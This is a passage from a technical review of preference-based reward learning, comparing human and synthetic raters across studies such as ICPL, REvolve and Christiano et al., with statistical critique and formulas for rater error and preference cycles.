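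These estimates make human picks look better than the published table does, at least for a user who plans to run the search once. But GPT-4o might also be more consistent than the older model, which would make the volunteers' runs look steadier for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

### A volunteer picks the slower humanoid

Yu and colleagues describe one humanoid run in detail. Its first round produced the six policies mentioned earlier, with scores from 0.192 to 5.937. The volunteer ruled out the two lowest-scoring policies because their humanoids mostly spun around, then compared the other four by how soon the humanoids ran out of view. That comparison correctly eliminated the policies scoring 2.744 and 2.517. The remaining two humanoids ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer wrongly judged the one scoring 4.520 to be faster than the one scoring 5.937.

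The volunteer's picks in the next four rounds scored 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983. The volunteer made another mistake in the fourth round, when a policy scoring 6.813 was available. Both times the volunteer chose the second-best policy, and the search still ended above the best score of the first round. Choosing one of the spinning humanoids would presumably have harmed the search more.

The mistakes' effect on the final result is harder to judge because nobody reran the search from the better policy. The run ended at 6.983, below both the best open-loop run (8.306) and the volunteers' best, as reported by Yu and colleagues (8.392).

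The code gives only weak evidence that the LLM learned much from the later picks. All five chosen rewards have the same terms: speed, an upright torso, and penalties for force, extreme joint angles and large motor commands. Only the constants differ, and they barely changed between the third and fifth rounds, so the score differences between those rounds may be mostly luck in training.

The three penalties also have the wrong sign. Each is the exponential of minus the effort, which is largest when the humanoid moves gently, and the code subtracts it from the reward. The reward function therefore slightly penalises gentle movement. With weights of 0.01 to 0.02 this hardly affects training, but the LLM repeated the mistake in every round. A volunteer watching videos couldn't have caught it, though an engineer reading the code might have.

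### HumanoidJump, a task with no score

The jumping task was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human". Height is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether a jump looks human. The most common result was what Yu and colleagues call a leg-lift jump, in which the humanoid raises one leg, pushes off with the other, then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. This would count as a success under a score based on leaving the ground.

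In the trial the ICPL paper describes, the volunteer passed over the leg-lift jump in the first round and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. An oracle that judged by height would have rejected the volunteer's first choice. This is the clearest case in the ICPL trials of a person adding something that the synthetic experiments could not have tested.

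Yu and colleagues conclude that preference feedback not only selects among samples but also reshapes the reward into a richer objective. The code for this trial doesn't support that conclusion well. The reward function kept the same four terms from the first round to the fifth. They rewarded upward movement, little sideways drift, low forces on the feet, and leg joints near their neutral position. The LLM mostly changed how steeply each term rose or fell. No term rewarded using both legs together, and the joint term, if anything, discouraged bending them. It seems more likely that training sometimes happened to produce a two-legged jump and the volunteer kept choosing it, which would still be useful but is selection among samples.

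Yu and colleagues ran open-loop sampling five times, with 36 rewards each time, and one volunteer picked the best video. Another 20 volunteers then saw that video and one from ICPL in random order, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If all 20 had been guessing, ICPL would have received 17 or more votes about once in 800 experiments. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar viewers who would prefer ICPL's video runs from 62 to 97 percent.

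The baseline was strong because a person had chosen it from so many candidates. However, all 20 votes compared the same two videos, so they are good evidence of which video people prefer but only a single comparison of the methods. Another ICPL run might have ended with a leg-lift jump, and another volunteer might have picked a better open-loop video. Voters were asked which jump they preferred, not whether either looked human. Because nobody wrote a reward for this task by hand, the vote also can't show whether ICPL did better than an engineer would have.

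### Ten raters per generation

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used 1,400 human comparisons, about 29 times as many as an ICPL run. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 reward functions, and ten people then judged 20 pairs of videos each. They chose the better video or declared a tie, and ticked boxes for what the agent did well or badly.

Elo ratings turned these choices into a score for each reward. All rewards start at 1500. If reward A has rating $\sigma_A$ and its opponent has $\sigma_B$, the expected result for A is

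$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}},$$

and after the comparison A's rating changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win against an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. A reward rated 1400 that beats one rated 1600 gains about 24, because its expected result was only 0.24.

The tasks were driving a simulated car, running as a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. Hazra and colleagues also ran an automatic version of REvolve, which used a hand-coded score and sent statistics on the reward terms to the LLM. They ran two similar versions of Eureka as well. A new group of people then compared the best policies from each method.

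| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Hand-coded reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The Elo ratings imply that REvolve with human feedback would win 57 to 60 percent of comparisons against the automatic version and about 74 percent against the hand-coded reward. These percentages are rough because Elo ratings depend on the number and order of the comparisons.

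People preferred the results of a search that people had guided, which isn't surprising. More surprisingly, the human-guided version also got a higher hand-coded score, even though the automatic version was optimised for that score. In the ICPL trials, by contrast, volunteers mostly did worse than the program on the score the program used.

Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback on the humanoid and hand tasks was too sparse. The humanoid's score is its average speed if it stays up for 1,000 steps and zero otherwise, so a fall at step 10 scores the same as a fall at step 990, though a person watching would easily rank them. But the human-guided search also gave the LLM the ticked boxes, which showed what to improve. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the choices and the comments, and it used only two seeds because training one generation for the driving task took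 50 hours on 16 GPUs.

The hand-coded rewards came from a smaller search than REvolve's. For driving, Hazra and colleagues list 17 sets of weights, which scored from 0.256 to 0.653, and used the best, while REvolve trained 112 policies. On the humanoid task, the hand-coded reward again favours balance, with 15 points per step for staying upright and about 3 for each metre per second of speed.

The driving results also show that a good score doesn't guarantee that the car can keep driving. After training in heavier traffic on REvolve's best reward, the car scored 0.68, not far below the human driver's 0.75, but it lasted 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000.

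### Comments instead of choices

Raters can explain what is wrong in a written comment, whereas a pick gives the LLM no reason for the choice. Xie and colleagues tested written comments on cube stacking, the task that no first attempt had solved reliably. They sampled three rewards with each of two prompts, one of which included an expert's reward for a similar task, and gave two rounds of comments. With the expert's example, comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent. The improvement was smaller without it, so comments worked better when the first attempt was already close.

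Comments also cleared up an ambiguous instruction. A user asked the LLM to make a four-legged robot lie down, and it wrote a reward that left the robot on its back. The user commented that the torso was upside down, and the LLM's next reward fixed this.

However, the researchers wrote these comments themselves. They followed the rule that a user sees only the video and the learning curve, not the code, but they still knew how reinforcement learning fails and what feedback helps an LLM. The learning curve may also have shown them the success rate. The trials show that an LLM can use good comments, but they don't show that most users would write them.

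Ma and colleagues deliberately kept their comments on the running humanoid colloquial, and the LLM wrote only one reward per round. Twenty students who had no part in the research later compared videos of this humanoid and the best one from Eureka's ordinary search, which had optimised speed alone. Most preferred the humanoid trained with comments. Their preference is good evidence that comments can convey a goal that the score leaves out. It doesn't show that several rounds of comments were necessary, because Ma and colleagues didn't include a humanoid whose first instruction already specified a steady, natural gait.

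### Ranking four gaits in minutes

People have to wait in these trials because every new reward requires training a new policy. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) avoids this wait by training one policy for a robot dog in advance. The policy takes five numbers that describe the reward: the desired speed, the desired tilt of the body, and one number for each of three gaits. Changing these numbers changes the robot's behaviour immediately.

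When a user asks for, say, a "happy" walk, GPT-4 proposes four settings and the robot performs them. The user ranks the four, which gives six pairwise comparisons, and the system uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the five numbers that best fit the ranking. GPT-4 fills in a short list of numbers and writes no reward code, so the problem is much easier than ICPL's.

In the live study, five people each described two behaviours and then ranked the results of four methods. They preferred this method to the alternatives 76.67 percent of the time (23 of 30 comparisons). On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 5.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the same learning method with random starting gaits, 3.9 for a single attempt by the LLM, and 4.2 for an LLM that the user could correct in words. Here, ranking four examples helped more than written corrections, perhaps because few people know how to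 describe a robot dog's gait.

The study has no baseline equivalent to open-loop sampling, which would simply keep the gait that the user ranked first among the four from GPT-4. Without that baseline, one can't tell how much the fitting step added beyond the user's choice.

In a larger study by Clark and colleagues, 11 people judged videos and preferred the new method 75.83 percent of the time. But those people apparently had no part in tuning the behaviours. The five emotions were the same as in the simulations, in which a program ranked the gaits according to settings that an expert had chosen. If the viewers had no part in the tuning, the study tests whether they agree with the expert's idea of a happy or angry walk, as applied by the program.

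| Trial | Who guided it | Task | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPL | 5 students | Five Isaac Gym tasks | Best and worst of six videos | 1 to 55 percent better than open-loop |
| ICPL | 2 students | Humanlike jump | Best and worst of six videos | 17 of 20 voters preferred it to open-loop |
| REvolve | 10 people per generation | Driving, running, opening a door | Pairwise choices and ticked boxes | Rated above the automatic version on all three |
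| Text2Reward | The researchers | Stacking cubes, lying down | Written comments | Stacking success from 0 to nearly 100 percent at best |
| Eureka | A person | Running | Written comments | Large majority of 20 voters preferred it |
| Clark and colleagues | 5 people | Robot-dog gaits | Ranking of four gaits | Preferred in 23 of 30 comparisons |

### What groups of this size can support

Two other trials from 2025 involved human feedback but no LLM-written reward code. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 labels for a robot arm opening a window, and a learned reward model that started from a rough hand-made reward did better than PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's total reward above it, so the labels weren't fully independent of that score. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 46 people in a public space to see how raters' characteristics relate to their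 feedback. The ICPL trials couldn't address that question because their seven volunteers were all students.

ICPL's Isaac Gym trials had five volunteers. Even if all five guided the search successfully, this would rule out only failure rates above 45 percent among similar people, at 95 percent confidence. The uncertainty may be greater, because Yu and colleagues do not make clear whether each volunteer worked on every task or did all five runs of a single task. In the second case, each row of their table reflects one person's judgement.

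Measuring the gap between people and a synthetic rater would take more runs as well as more people. On ShadowHand, runs scored an estimated average of 9.7 with volunteers and 11.0 with the synthetic rater. Given the spreads Yu and colleagues report, an experiment would need about 19 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that size. They had five of each, and every run with volunteers took two to three days.

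The existing trials show that a person with no access to a score can steer an LLM towards a jump that other people prefer, and that a search can recover after a rater picks the second-best candidate. The trials are too small to show how often either happens, or how much of a synthetic rater's advantage a typical person would keep.

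## Human and synthetic labels compared on the same behaviour

The volunteer who guided the humanoid run described above chose a slower figure over a faster one in two of five rounds, but this result comes from only one person and 30 videos. Several much larger studies compare people with a synthetic rater by having both judge the same behaviour or train the same kind of agent.

None of these studies tests LLM-written rewards, so they bear on them only indirectly. Most fit a reward model to the labels, and a few train a policy on the labels directly. Both approaches usually need hundreds or thousands of labels, often on clips a second or two long, while an ICPL search uses a few dozen judgements of full videos. The evidence about the raters should still carry over, especially about when and why people disagree with a hand-coded score.

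### Contractors and an oracle in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the first large comparison of human and synthetic labels. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds over each pair. In parallel runs, an oracle made the same kind of comparison using the reference reward.

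On most of the eight simulated robot tasks, human labels did slightly worse than the oracle's synthetic labels. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. The exception was Ant, where human labels did clearly better. The contractors had been told to favour clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped the agent learn. The reference reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage on Ant may therefore come more from a well-chosen instruction than from human judgement.

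Christiano and colleagues also made the comparison easier for people by removing the penalty for large motor forces from the reference rewards, because people can't see those forces in a video. If a reference reward keeps such a penalty, as the one for Isaac Gym's humanoid does, labels from an oracle that uses it depend partly on forces a human rater can't see.

On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels performed about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often only matched agents trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. This may be because contractors made mistakes, labelled inconsistently with one another, and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels in some stages of training. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

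In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human labels beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the game's score. An agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the contractors who gave the labels tended to reward any progress towards passing.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five runs, so the differences on individual tasks could be due to chance. The explanations for Ant and Enduro are still plausible. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback.

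### Mistakes and different aims in Atari

A year later, some of the same researchers tried to find out why human labels did worse. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 labels. Human labels did about as well as synthetic ones in most games, better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

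Human labels can be worse than an oracle's because a rater makes a mistake or because the rater correctly applies a standard that differs from the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues estimated the raters' mistake rate at 5 to 10 percent. When they added random mistakes to the oracle's labels at the same rate, the mistakes made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and each informative label matters more.

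Random mistakes therefore don't explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong. In both games the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent learned to let the ball drop sometimes, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge the rater penalised deaths, which don't affect the score, and the agent became passive.

Much like the contractors who rewarded progress in Enduro, these raters favoured behaviour that usually leads to a good result. Whether that helps seems to depend on whether the agent can collect the reward repeatedly without getting the result. The potential shaping described earlier avoids this problem by subtracting the agent's bonus when it retreats. A rater who likes to see the ball hit makes no such correction. Randomly flipping 5 to 10 percent of an oracle's labels would not reproduce the effect of this preference.

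### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple ran the most thorough test of the synthetic rater in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one policy on human labels, one on an oracle's labels and one directly on the reference reward, which served as a ceiling.

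Training lasted 500,000 steps. Ten rounds of feedback between steps 10,000 and 190,000 each added 100 labelled pairs, for a total of 1,000 per policy. Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or answer that they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers showed the crowd 200 pairs per round so that at least 100 would be usable. In all, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

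The table shows the reference reward each policy earned, as a fraction of what the ceiling policy earned at the same stage of training. The figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Task | Human, up to last feedback round | Synthetic, up to last feedback round | Human, afterwards | Synthetic, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
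| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human and synthetic labels gave almost the same results up to the last round. After that, the synthetic labels did better on every task, and much better on standing. The standard deviations for the later period are only 0.03 to 0.05, so even the smallest gap is unlikely to be noise.

From the second round on, the crowd and the oracle judged different clips, because each policy's earlier labels affected its behaviour and the new clips came from that behaviour. The first round is the cleanest comparison, because no policy had yet received any information about its task. In that round, the crowd and the oracle judged the same pairs for all three tasks, and Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on each set of labels for another 20,000 steps. They also trained policies on only the 100 pairs people agreed on most, and on only the 100 people agreed on least.

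| Task | Synthetic labels | Human labels, random 100 | Human labels, highest agreement | Human labels, lowest agreement | Share of labels matching the oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 75% |
| Run | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 58% |

Human labels gave better policies on all three tasks. The running result is weaker evidence than it appears, because running takes longer to learn than standing. After so little training, even the ceiling policy can't have learned much, so almost any policy would score close to 1.

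The crowd's labels often differed from the oracle's but produced better policies. Some of the mismatches are probably ties rather than opposite preferences, because the crowd often called a pair equal and the oracle never did in this round. When a figure is flailing at random, one clip will still have a slightly higher total reward than the other, and the oracle labels that clip as better, just as it would if the figure had stood up. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd's labels worked better because they included ties.

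The last columns of the table fit that explanation only partly. Choosing the labels with the highest agreement made the policies worse at standing and walking and slightly better at running, as one would expect if split votes carry useful information. But the labels with the lowest agreement gave the worst results of all, so split votes alone aren't enough. A mixture of clear and unclear cases may train the reward model better than either kind alone. Whatever the reason, paying for extra raters to keep only the unanimous labels looks like poor value.

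### Why the gap opened late

Metcalf and colleagues think that people can no longer guide a policy once its behaviour gets close to the target. Early in training, one clip in a pair may show a figure on the floor and the other a figure half upright. Later, both may show a competent walk, and the difference in reward may be too small for a person to see, although the oracle can still measure it.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the walking and running tasks, the share of ties fell at first, then began to rise again around the middle of the feedback period. In the walking task, the crowd's labels also matched the oracle's less often in the last two rounds.

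However, people came to agree with each other more, whereas they should have agreed less if they could no longer tell the clips apart. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Standing fits the proposed explanation least. It had by far the largest gap, yet people increasingly preferred one clip to the other, and their labels matched the oracle's slightly more often towards the end.

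On standing, the problem may have been the reward model rather than the raters' eyesight. After step 190,000 each policy trained for another 310,000 steps with no new labels, so any behaviour the reward model had wrongly learned to favour went uncorrected. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in three Atari games, where agents trained on a fixed reward model learned to exploit its errors while their real scores fell. The oracle's reward model was also fixed, but it remained more reliable. Metcalf and colleagues also say that the crowd's reward models generalised less well to unfamiliar behaviour. Another ten rounds of feedback would show whether the crowd had reached its limit or stopped too soon.

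A single rater would probably have done worse than this crowd, and most systems that learn from people get only one answer per question. If each person independently picked the better clip 60 percent of the time, a majority of 50 would pick it about 90 percent of the time. But voting cancels only independent errors. If most of the 50 like a certain posture that the reward ignores, the majority vote will favour it more consistently than any one of them would.

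### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

Human labels look much worse in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026). Yang, Hsu and colleagues examined two sets of human labels for Adroit pen, a task in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation. The labels came from *Preference Transformer* (2023), a paper on predicting human preferences from the history of a clip. In one set, 60 percent of the labels contradicted the reference reward, compared with 55 percent in the other.

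Yang and colleagues treat these contradictions as noise. To test the effect of such noise, they flipped a growing share of the synthetic labels for a simulated four-legged robot. As the share approached 50 percent, every method they tested got worse, and their own method's lead shrank. They conclude that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their results with the pen.

The check shows that random errors at this rate would be ruinous, which is almost true by definition, since labels with half their answers flipped at random contain no information. It doesn't show that the human errors were random. A rater who guesses contradicts the reward about half the time. With 100 labels, guessing would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3 percent of the time, and with 1,000 labels almost never. Unless the set is small, a contradiction rate of 60 percent suggests that people consistently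 preferred something the reward penalizes.

The scores also suggest that the labels contain some useful information. On the set with 60 percent contradictions, the method of Yang and colleagues scored 70.2, and DPPO, a method from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), scored 76.3. On the other set, Yang and colleagues' method scored 89.0 and DPPO scored 75.1. A third method scored 4.5 and 14.4 with the same labels, so the task isn't so easy that any method succeeds.

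That doesn't prove the labels were good either. All these methods learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings. Many offline methods stay close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is competent they can score well even with a wrong reward. Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on other data to avoid this effect, and for the pen they added a term that rewards imitating the recorded actions. If reversing every human label and training again left the scores unchanged, that would show the labels had hardly mattered.

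People may plausibly have misjudged the pen, because angles are hard to follow on video, as ICPL's volunteers found with its robot hands. But a careful rater could also contradict the reward by judging something else. Suppose the reward at each step depends on how well the pen is aligned. In one clip the pen starts out aligned and slips out of alignment, and in another it starts far off and ends up aligned. The first clip can easily have the higher total reward, though most people would presumably choose the second.

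### Good decisions instead of high totals

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turned this idea into a formula. The usual assumption, on which the Bradley–Terry formula rests, is that people compare the total reward in each clip, which the researchers call the partial return. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two clips and $\Sigma r$ is the total reward in a clip, that formula with $\beta = 1$ becomes

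$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The alternative is that people compare how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward an agent could still collect from state $s$ onwards. If the environment involves no chance, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ is

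$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_k)\big),$$

and the probability of preferring the first clip is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big).$$

Regret is the most reward the agent could have got from the start, minus the reward it collected and the most it can still get. It is zero if every move was the best available.

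Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move and gets 50 for the move that reaches its destination. From ten moves away, the best it can do is nine moves at −1 and a last one at 50, or 41 points. In one clip it drives three moves towards the destination. It collects −3 and ends seven moves away, where $V^*$ is 44, so its regret is 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0. In another clip it drives three moves in the wrong direction. It also collects −3 but ends 13 moves away, where $V^*$ is 38, so its regret is 6. Because the clips have equal totals, the first formula gives a person a 50 percent chance of choosing either one, while the second gives a 99.8 percent chance of choosing the van going the right way.

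When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues use a version that compares each action's expected result with that of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win then still counts as a poor decision, although its total reward is high.

To see which formula describes people better, the researchers had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge pairs of clips of a van on a ten-by-ten grid. The workers first learned the rewards as amounts of money and practised driving the van, then judged 40 to 50 pairs each. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

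They measured each formula by its average loss on preferences it hadn't seen, where lower is better. Random guessing gets 0.69, the partial return got 0.62 and regret got 0.57. Both improvements are modest, but neither formula could have come near zero, because each answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the prediction. When the researchers looked at pairs with the same difference in total reward, they found that people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

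The formula also affected what an agent learned. With roughly 20 to 90 human preferences, reward functions fitted with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the partial-return formula. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret formula usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the pairs to help the partial-return formula. Without those pairs, the partial-return formula led to policies worse than driving at random.

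The researchers had taught these people the reference reward rather than letting them decide what the van should do. So a rater whose label contradicts an oracle's may be judging by the same goal but looking beyond the end of the clip, and the label needn't be a mistake. The contractors who rewarded progress in Enduro could well have been doing this, since a car that is about to pass another has earned nothing yet but is in a good position.

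The evidence comes from one small grid in which bad moves are easy to spot. The regret formula assumes that people can recognise good play, which is less likely when they are judging a robot hand than a van on a map. How people judge may also change. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports human studies on whether researchers can bring people's answers closer to the formula that a learning algorithm assumes.

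### Where the two kinds of label agree and where they part

Replacing human labels with synthetic ones can improve one method's results and worsen another's. *Preference Transformer* reports that older methods did better with a synthetic rater than with people on some easy tasks, such as locomotion, and warns that tests with synthetic raters can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, one combination of methods did much worse with synthetic labels than with human ones, while two others hardly changed. An experiment with a synthetic rater can therefore give a wrong estimate of how well each method would do with people and of the gap between two methods. This matters when results are close, as they were for ICPL and open-loop sampling on some tasks, but it is unlikely to matter for the robot-hand tasks, where ICPL was far ahead of the older methods.

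Human labels also vary. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which presents a platform for collecting labels from crowds, notes that the experimental set-up and the number of annotators can change final performance considerably. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list factors that synthetic raters leave out, including fatigue, distraction, delay and misunderstanding of the task. They knew of no study that had measured the effect of fatigue in reinforcement learning. In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly compared the choices of human and simulated teachers and the behaviour of the resulting agents. Their study had 18 users, enough to detect only large differences between groups.

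People and oracles lead to similar policies when the clips differ in ways that are easy to see and affect the score, such as whether a figure is standing. This can happen even when a quarter or more of the individual labels differ. People and oracles diverge when the score depends on something invisible, like motor force, or when people reward a habit that the score ignores, like hitting the ball. They also diverge when a clip ends before good play has raised the score, and perhaps when two behaviours are both close to the target.

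The problem of short clips should matter least for LLM-written rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that if two clips start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and nothing is random, the regret formula gives the same answer as the total reward. A rater who watches whole episodes from the same starting point doesn't have to guess what happens after the clip ends. Systems like ICPL show full videos, so their raters are closer to this case than raters who compare clips of a second or two.

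Nearly identical behaviours are a bigger concern. As a search goes on, the candidates in a round can become hard for a person to tell apart, while an oracle still ranks them by its score without error. Experiments with oracles therefore probably overstate how much the later rounds would gain if a person ranked the candidates.

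## Theory and simulation of wrong and inconsistent rankings

A rater who confuses two good runners does less damage than one who mistakes a spinning humanoid for a runner, even if both make the same number of mistakes. Researchers have studied this damage mathematically and by adding known kinds of error to an oracle's answers. Their results come from work on demonstrations and learned reward models, so they apply to searches like ICPL only by analogy.

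### Random errors

Suppose a rater gets a fixed share $e$ of all comparisons wrong, whatever the clips show. If $p$ is the probability that this rater would prefer clip 1 without the errors, the observed probability is

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

With an error rate $e$ of 20 percent, a preference $p$ of 0.73 weakens to a $p'$ of 0.64. If $e$ is below 0.5, $p'$ is above 0.5 whenever $p$ is, so enough labels will still put the two clips in the right order.

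The errors do reduce how much each label conveys. If one clip is clearly better, a label carries

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit without errors, 0.53 at an error rate of 10 percent, 0.28 at 20 percent, 0.12 at 30 percent and 0.03 at 40 percent. At 40 percent, it takes about 34 labels to convey as much as one error-free label.

Random errors also distort the size of the differences between clips, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. Suppose someone fits the Bradley–Terry formula to labels of which 20 percent are wrong. A true gap of 1 point then looks like 0.57, a gap of 5 points looks like 1.36, and no gap can look larger than $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. If no clip shows more than one gain, the reward model will score three gains of 1 point (1.71 in total) higher than a single gain of 5 points (1.36). An agent trained on that model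 could choose the wrong behaviour, even though the model ranks every pair of clips correctly.

### Systematic errors

Errors that depend on what the clips show can do more harm than random errors, even at the same overall rate. A rater might judge running humanoids by speed but always reject one with flailing arms. If this reverses the correct choice in one pair in ten, the overall error rate is 10 percent, the same as for a rater who mislabels one pair in ten at random. But the error rate on the affected pairs is 100 percent, so collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong order for those pairs. An agent trained with this reward model may give up speed to keep its arms still.

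Whether that counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. Either way, the usual formula models this rater incorrectly because it assumes that only the hand-coded score matters.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how far a slightly wrong model of a person can distort the inferred reward. They studied demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, rather than comparisons. In the worst case, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the demonstrations, so the model is nearly right overall but wrong about the data used to infer the reward.

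Such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, and Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's actual choices $\pi^*$ depart from the model's predictions $\tilde\pi$. The constant $c$ measures how strongly each choice distinguishes between possible rewards. Halving the divergence therefore halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred reward.

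The result requires people to respond to rewards in an orderly way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Simulated people who were short-sighted, or who overestimated their control over the environment, fitted the predicted pattern. So did a model of ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model came closer to their actual play.

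In all these experiments, however, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The guarantee doesn't extend to the neural networks that most preference-based methods use as reward models, because it requires a unique best setting of the parameters, and swapping two hidden units in a network changes the parameters without changing the output.

### Preference cycles

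A rater's choices can also be inconsistent even when none of them looks like a mistake. Suppose three humanoids run at speeds of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8, and the slower ones have smoother gaits. The rater can't see a speed difference below 0.5. They choose the faster humanoid when they can see a difference and the smoother one when they can't. They prefer the first humanoid to the second and the second to the third, because each pair looks equally fast. But they prefer the third to the first, which is visibly slower.

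No reward function can reproduce these choices, because each humanoid would need a higher total than itself. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same total, so it predicts a 50% chance for either option in every choice.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. If three people rank three videos ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. REvolve pools the choices of ten people into Elo ratings, which would tend to be similar for such videos. The ratings would look the same if nobody had a strong preference.

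Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, handle disagreement by sorting simulated users into groups whose labels a single reward model can explain, then training one policy per group. Pooling the labels within a group reduces the effect of random errors without averaging away real differences in taste. Because the users mark single clips as good or bad, this method can't detect cycles either.

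ICPL's raters choose only the best and worst of six videos. Any such pair of picks fits some consistent ranking, so the picks can't reveal a cycle, but a cycle can still affect which video wins. Suppose the rater with the three humanoids watches them one at a time and keeps the better one so far. If they start with the first and second, the third wins. If they start with the second and third, the first wins. Asking about every pair in a batch of six would reveal a cycle, but it would take 15 comparisons instead of ICPL's nine.

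### Five simulated raters that err

To test how well learning methods cope with imperfect raters, Lee and colleagues built five variations on the oracle into B-Pref. All are special cases of one procedure, which starts from an extended Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\big)}$$

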